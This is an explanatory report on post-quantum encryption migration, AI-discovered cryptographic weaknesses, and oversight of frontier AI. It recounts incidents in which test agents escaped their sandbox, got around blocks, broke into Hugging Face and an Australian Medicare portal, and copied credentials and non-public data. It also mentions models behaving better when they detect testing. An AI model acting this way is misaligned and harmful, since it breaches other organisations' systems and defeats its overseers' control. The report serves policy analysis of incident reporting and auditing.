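Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to migrate to new encryption, and its current encryption will be broken in 12 years. It sends its last record under the old encryption in year 5, and that record must stay secret until year 15. An attacker who copied the record can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years. Records sent before year 2 are safe because they no longer need to be secret by year 12. The table shows how the longest exposure changes if the break comes sooner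 or the hospital migrates faster.

| Years until a break | Migration takes 5 years | Migration takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 years | None |
| 8 | 7 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 9 years | 6 years |

If current encryption is broken in six years, a hospital that replaced it overnight still could not protect the records it had sent that morning. Those records would be exposed for the last four years that they needed to stay private. Faster migration limits how much more data attackers can collect.

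Estimates of z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, have been falling. Many experts used to expect a break in the mid-2030s. In 2026, Google announced a much better quantum method for attacking elliptic curves, and a company called Oratomic estimated that about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough to break one common curve. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Cloudflare then set a 2029 target for making all its products quantum-proof. Yellow's *Cloudflare Follows Google, Sets 2029 Deadline To Go Quantum-Proof* reported that a break could come as early as 2032.

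These estimates all assume that an attacker must first build a quantum computer. If the undisclosed weaknesses can also be exploited with ordinary computers, z could be much smaller. Few people outside the companies and agencies can know whether this is the case.

By April 2026, more than 65% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, up from just over 35% in 2025. Signatures are further behind, and Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg told Yellow they are harder to upgrade. Encryption is easier because only the two computers at either end of a connection have to change.

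### Anthropic's lattice result

The warning came two days after Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic stated that the withheld weaknesses have nothing to do with those papers. Many people had assumed a connection, and NDTV Profit (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, noted that the agencies had not made clear whether there was one.

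The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. Such a method can still be useless in practice. For example, if a hypothetical old attack took 2ⁿ steps on a key of size n and a new one took n²⁰, the new attack would be about 8 billion times slower at n = 100 and would become faster only when n passed about 143.

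Against the actual standards, the new method is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers who assessed the papers, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would not break the smallest versions of the two standards, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. The algorithm also does not help an attacker with an ordinary computer.

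Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key methods available, but the result has lowered its long-term confidence in them. Both use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster but may also give an attacker something to exploit. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack these patterns and are less efficient.

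Designers usually respond to a better attack by making keys longer. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported that the review group found that, under certain assumptions, longer keys would add much less protection against quantum attacks than people had believed. The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether they could ever make it practical.

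An AI model recently weakened a proposed replacement. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. Nobody was using it yet, so the discovery did no damage and may have prevented harm later.

The agencies are therefore asking organisations to move from methods with an undisclosed weakness to methods with a published but distant one. This is still sensible advice because, as the review group pointed out, delay would prolong the use of systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. The NSA continues to recommend the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which one investor took as a rebuke to people who had declared lattice cryptography dead (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift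 as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026)).

The group recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, a hybrid would have a 1% chance of failing. A common hybrid pairs ML-KEM, which is based on lattices, with an elliptic curve method. If Prince's hint is right, the elliptic curve method may add little protection, and the connection's security would depend almost entirely on ML-KEM. That would strengthen the case for the group's request that NIST standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography, even if they are less efficient. Of the three standards NIST published in 2024, only SLH-DSA avoids lattices, and it cannot be used to agree on keys.

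### How the migration compares with Y2K

The first steps are much the same as the Y2K stages of inventory, assessment and repair. CISA (2023), together with the NSA and NIST, had already advised organisations to draw up a plan, list their cryptography, assess the risks and talk to their suppliers. The NSA's new instructions also start with an inventory. The agency wants owners to first make the fixes that quickly reach the most systems, and to isolate equipment they cannot upgrade soon, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*.

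Many applications and devices include their own copy of the encryption code, so one organisation may have to find and update a large number of copies. Organisations that start late are also less likely to find little to repair than late starters were in 1999, because most embedded chips did not use the date, while almost everything that connects to a network today uses encryption.

Y2K programmers could also rely on their replacement, because no later discovery could make a four-digit year ambiguous in 2000. A new encryption method, however, may turn out to be weak after organisations have adopted it. Experts therefore urge organisations to build systems that let them swap algorithms without rebuilding everything around them. This costs more now but makes the next migration cheaper.

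Suppliers matter as much as they did in the 1990s. The NSA told system owners to check that their vendors were ready, and from 1 January 2027 new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms. When a company like Cloudflare upgrades, it protects many customers who have never heard of post-quantum cryptography, just as software makers' patches protected shops in Italy. An upgraded server can usually still communicate with an older browser by using the old method. This fallback makes it safer to upgrade first than in the assurance problem, where a firm that repairs alone loses its money, but it also lets the old encryption remain in use.

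Joint testing can achieve less here than it did for Y2K. Banks and brokers could set their clocks to January 2000 and see what broke. Two firms can likewise test whether their systems connect using ML-KEM and whether its larger messages slow them down, but not whether it will withstand an attack that nobody has invented yet. The nearest equivalent is for skilled people to keep trying to break it. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try, because only failed attacks can make anyone trust cryptography more.

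President Trump signed an order on post-quantum migration in June 2026, and a White House budget office memo set dates for federal agencies. Their most important systems must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, and their other systems must follow by 2035 (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). Federal contractors have until the end of 2030. Britain wants organisations with high-value data to finish by the start of 2031, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, although its general timetable runs to 2035.

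Some companies have chosen much earlier dates. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule, and Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. That pace would be very unusual for most organisations. Qryptonic (2025), a security vendor, cites a NIST paper that found the earlier change from the Triple DES cipher to AES took 23 years.

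Nobody can tell from these dates when the old encryption will fail. With Y2K, everybody knew the exact deadline, and nobody gained by triggering the error early. With encryption, a foreign intelligence service may find the same weaknesses and has good reason to exploit them secretly. A bank would probably not notice that its messages were being read, so a long period without reported attacks would be even weaker evidence of safety than the lack of major failures in January 2000.

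An unknown deadline also makes it easier to put off the work. A private hospital pays for its migration today, but its patients would suffer most of the harm if someone read their records in ten years. The June order binds agencies and reaches contractors, but the December statements set no new requirements for hospitals or most other private firms. This is largely a free-rider problem, so stronger rules or subsidies would probably do more than another warning to get these firms to migrate.

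### A warning that outsiders cannot check

Telling the government first and publishing later made sense for several reasons. The PHP maintainers needed about two months to prepare a repair, but replacing public-key encryption takes years, so publishing the flaw after the usual 90 days would leave nearly everyone exposed. Confidential disclosure also let the agencies brief competing companies and get them to issue one recommendation. If a single AI company had announced that its model had weakened the internet's encryption, it would have had a harder time convincing others that the announcement was more than publicity.

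Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. OpenAI and Anthropic found encryption weaknesses separately, which suggests that other capable laboratories could find them too. Sabin and Olson (2026) point out in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* that an undisclosed method is also an obvious target for spies. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

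The vague wording quickly caused confusion. The National Law Review's *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning* (2026) said that AI could now circumvent "existing quantum cryptography", which neither the agencies nor the companies had claimed. Even companies that had received briefings reportedly asked the government for more detail (Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026)). Anthropic's lattice papers had set off rumours before their release. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure people that major cryptocurrencies were unaffected (The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026)).

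Outsiders have some evidence that the warning is serious. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, but his agency works closely with the NSA, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Several of the companies that signed the joint statement also sell cloud or security services that customers may buy when they upgrade. The best public evidence is probably that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare are rushing their own migrations, which takes money and staff time.

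The threat from quantum computers had already given most organisations a good reason to migrate, so their inability to check the warning matters less for deciding whether to migrate than for deciding how fast. A hospital with a fixed budget cannot judge whether to replace its encryption next year at the expense of other repairs unless it knows roughly how much damage an attack would do.

The government may also want to limit who looks for further weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The Financial Times described a request to confine the research to small teams that work closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The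 NSA has not confirmed either account. In a joint statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries, which AFP took as a sign that their work was continuing. Confining the research to small teams would reduce the risk of theft, but halting it would leave defenders waiting for someone else to find the next weakness. The NSA's interest in breaking foreign codes is another reason for someone outside the agency to review such requests.

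When Google announced its better method for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which let outsiders verify mathematically that it had the method without learning how it worked. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to provide more evidence in a similar way, although rivals could still learn from a proof which problem to work on. They could also show the work to independent cryptographers sworn to secrecy, who would publish only a rough estimate of the resources an attack would require.

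On 30 November, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing with both companies and several agencies on whether AI could break encryption and what resources the government needs to protect its networks.

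## AI agents that broke into outside systems, and who was told

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the encryption weaknesses before they told the public. OpenAI had been slower to report problems in its own tests. In June and July 2026, its AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers, learned who had broken into its systems a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI told the Australian government about a break-in at one of the government's health portals 84 days after an agent got in.

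### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents got onto the internet anyway and searched other companies' systems for answers to test problems. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct answer by then, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

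Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and described it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had also notified law enforcement.

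On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files they had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI asked about these, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

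Each company's evidence was much more informative when combined with the other's, just as brokers found some date errors only by running their systems together. Hugging Face's early announcement helped because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it found the passwords. But OpenAI's own alert started the search.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same, but OpenAI reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop it. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. The leaders who handled it did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the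 company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. As with MCAS at Boeing, some employees had seen the danger, but the people who could have dealt with it did not understand it.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report. It did not name one company whose service the agents had used, calling it "Organization 1". The research groups METR and Redwood Research released an independent investigation the same day. By then, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

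### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

The Australian case began earlier, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), during an internal test in which OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines. The agent tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the files contained combined health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

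Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The table divides the time between the break-in and the government's announcement into stages. Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

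| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not know about the incident | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia knows but the prime minister's office does not | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knows but the public does not | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI therefore spent 55 of the 84 days unaware of the incident. A rule requiring it to report the incident as soon as it found out would have shortened the delay by at most 29 days. To shorten it further, OpenAI would have needed to watch its agents more closely.

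ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", which is not a very good reason. Defence Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If so, the company met a senior minister three weeks after recording the break-in and still sent the news to a public inbox.

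The email was also slow to reach people inside the government. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September, after a weekend, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline. They rated the incident "low" in impact, which was probably fair, but the rating gave them little reason to alert anyone senior. Ministers' offices outside the responsible department did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

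By then, officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before they did. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". A staff member had seen news reports of a new OpenAI policy to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have been 28 August, 13 days before the email.

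### What OpenAI said in October

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had seen the matter as technical and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify victims even when it did not fully understand what had happened, and that it had begun to monitor models in real time during training. As a result, he said, it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours.

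He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare incident without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is the strongest reason to require notice from the developer, because Services Australia, unlike Hugging Face, had not detected its incident and so could not announce it.

OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI showed some good faith by sending these notices, because many of the organisations would probably never have known otherwise. The notices also show how many incidents OpenAI had failed to catch at the time.

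Later findings made the Australian case look slightly worse. In September, Marles had described the agent's visits to three other government websites as "entirely normal". The timeline in Information Age shows that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state websites.

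On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the Hugging Face attack had led the company to check "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for break-ins at Australian government websites, and that it had found none. The well-publicised attack led at least two developers to search their old records.

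### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian inquiry that they could decide whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Some laws elsewhere require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to these developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

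The last row of the table gives what OpenAI's deadline for reporting the Medicare incident would have been if the law had covered it and the reporting period had started on 12 August.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under a voluntary code |
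| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Medicare report due | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August |

Each of these dates was at least two weeks before the actual notice. But probably none of the three laws would have required a report on the Medicare incident.

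California requires a report when the theft of a model or a loss of control over one causes death or injury, or when a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads file names on a statistics portal falls far below that threshold. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it close to California's, so it would very likely treat these cases the same way.

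The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. A regulator might have argued that unauthorised access to a government server was such a breach, but Australia rated the impact as low. The Act also mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market, and OpenAI had not released this one.

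Even a report made on time would have gone to a regulator in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, because these laws are mainly designed to inform regulators. Services Australia would have depended on that regulator to pass on the news. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and EU officials must keep business secrets confidential. This confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but it also prevents a victim from looking up the report.

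The laws would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case either. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, which was faster than any of the deadlines required. An earlier report would have had to be about the agents' behaviour in June. A 72-hour deadline starting with the alert of 27 June would have ended on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But staff saw no need to stop the test, so they would hardly have classified the behaviour as a critical safety incident.

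California's highest penalty for one violation is also about what OpenAI was spending on its search every two days. A large developer would worry more about its reputation than about a fine of that size, but the EU's penalty could cost it hundreds of millions.

### Australia's plan

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developers and users did not intend (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). A requirement to report misaligned behaviour would almost certainly cover the Medicare incident, since it does not depend on how much harm the agent does.

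The government also plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is considering a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

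None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, and the government does not expect to introduce its bill until 2027. Britain is at an earlier stage. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British rules.

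### Compulsory reports or protected ones

The case for compulsory reporting is that a developer may be the only one that knows its agent broke in, yet disclosure embarrasses the developer and mostly benefits the victim. This resembles a free-rider problem, which trust alone does not solve. OpenAI supported a compulsory rule partly because it would set "clear expectations". Kwon said the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary notices. A common deadline would also stop a careful company from looking worse than a rival that keeps quiet.

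However, if the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it chose to search old records, and it then faced a prime minister's anger and calls for its prosecution. Another developer might decide it is safer to delete its records or leave them unread. Heavy penalties for what a company finds make this more likely, unless the law also requires the company to monitor its agents.

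A deadline may also achieve little by itself. Australian law gives organisations 30 days to assess whether a suspected privacy breach is serious enough to report. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, an audit found that Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

The alternative is voluntary reporting with legal protection, as in the 1998 Y2K law. The best model is probably NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which works well for near misses because a person who has hurt nobody can describe a mistake at little risk. Protected reporting might have suited the events of late May and 27 June, when OpenAI's agents had left their test environment but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported them, other developers could have checked their own tests for the same behaviour.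 Anthropic, whose incidents went back to April, might have found them sooner.

But AI developers differ from pilots in ways that weaken the comparison. A pilot who stays silent risks losing their licence if someone else reports the event, and air traffic controllers or other crew members often see it too. If a portal's owner doesn't notice an agent breaking in, often only the developer knows. NASA's system also collects reports from many individual pilots, whereas only a few large companies train frontier models, and their lawyers would probably review every report.

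A law could set clear deadlines for incident reports and also limit how regulators use them, as the Australian parliamentary committee recommended. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not penalise a company based on information it had to report about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and punish the company for what they found. The US Congress took much the same approach in 1998 with its special Y2K questionnaires.

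The Medicare case suggests two changes to current laws. Developers should have to give notice whenever an agent gets into someone else's system without permission, even if it does little damage, because they cannot know what the victim considers harmless. They should also have to notify the victim directly, as well as a regulator, within a few days of reasonably suspecting a break-in, without waiting for a full investigation. OpenAI met the 48-hour mark in New South Wales, so this is feasible for a company that monitors its tests.

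Near misses are harder to define in law, and there may be many of them. A regulator that demanded a report of every odd action in billions of test runs would face the same backlog as the open-source maintainers who received more bug reports than they could read. Protecting developers from penalties when they report near misses would probably produce more useful reports than requiring the reports by law, provided that developers still had to tell the victims of actual break-ins.

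## Testing agreements, audits and laws for frontier AI

Incident reports help only after an AI agent has done something wrong. Governments also test models for dangerous abilities before developers release them. Since autumn 2026, a few outside evaluators have been able to study models while developers are still training and using them internally. Nearly all of this testing is voluntary in the United States. The European Union has binding rules and can make a developer withdraw a model.

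### Government tests before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for abilities that could help with cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American developer now took part, although its list omitted Meta.

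The agreements cover tests before and after release, some of them in classified settings. CAISI said in its announcement that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A public model may refuse to help plan an attack, but testers also need to know what a criminal could get from it after defeating the safeguards. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it was also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test systems without exposing confidential data.

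In 2024 the American and British governments ran an early joint test of a frontier AI model, OpenAI's o1. The American testers gave it 40 public hacking exercises. It solved 18 of them (45%), and the best of the other models they tried solved 14 (35%), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The two governments published the results on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released o1. Neither government's testers had the legal power to delay the release.

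Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on developers' consent, but it has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One CAISI director left within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was led by an acting head.

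The centre had also stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics worried that the White House might soften its findings to suit the industry. It is hard to tell who is right while the findings remain secret. Developers can still fix the faults that the centre finds, but a hospital can't use the findings to choose between two models.

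In May, the US administration was reportedly considering compulsory review of AI models before release, because of the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In August, it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. More than a month later, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

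Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than tests usually take place. Companies often use models internally long before releasing them. Some risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use and how its staff respond to an alarm. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

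### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models. As a first step, he pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they assess.

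OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to check four claims:

- Training did not reward models for secretly working against their developer.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
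- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

In the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected unreleased models, relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo had proposed this method in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), drawing partly on how auditors work in other dangerous industries. Specific claims are easier to check than a general assurance of safety because one clear counterexample can refute them, but they are much harder to confirm. If a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 runs and Apollo examines 50,000 runs chosen at random, there is about a 61% chance that it will find no misbehaviour, although a billion runs would contain about 10,000 cases.

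Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This could be a serious restriction, because employees may know things that official documents omit. Some Boeing employees, for example, knew things about the MAX that were missing from the certification documents.

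METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can choose what to investigate within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked like contract work. The fourth evaluator is Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomed all four agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's promise. He appears to be right because OpenAI gives evaluators what each assessment needs, while an employee can follow a problem from one team to another.

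Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries interviews by CNBC. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which could weaken an assessment even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

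In the same article, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay the evaluators. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so at least one group can do substantial work. It has also reported that attackers stole a key to public models in one incident and probed its systems in another. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies.

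### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it again, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

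The two-page accord creates no legal duties, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary commitments. It does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe one way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

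In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, and public interest and religious groups. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

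The first deadlines came from a meeting with the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee review by the same date. An auditor hired by the December deadline may therefore start work before the company has set its standards.

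By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had made the clearest progress. METR had started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. It was too early to judge the other signatories by the December and January deadlines, none of which had passed. A company that breaks its commitments may still face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that mislead consumers about their practices.

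### European powers and California's audit bills

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or through independent experts. It can then require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the EU system is closer to product recall than to aircraft certification.

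California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but does not make them hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have allowed approved private bodies to certify AI models and given the developers a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would have gone further than the 1998 Y2K law, which protected statements about a product but left its maker liable if the product failed. A certifier that competed for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct.

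| Arrangement | Duty | Who checks | What the public learns | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Developers volunteer models | CAISI | Little since the centre stopped publishing | None |
| White House accord | Four layers of control, by promise | An auditor for each company | Depends on the company and auditor | None in the accord |
| Embedded evaluators | Terms agreed with each evaluator | METR, Apollo and others | Published reports, with possible redactions | Mainly lost reputation |
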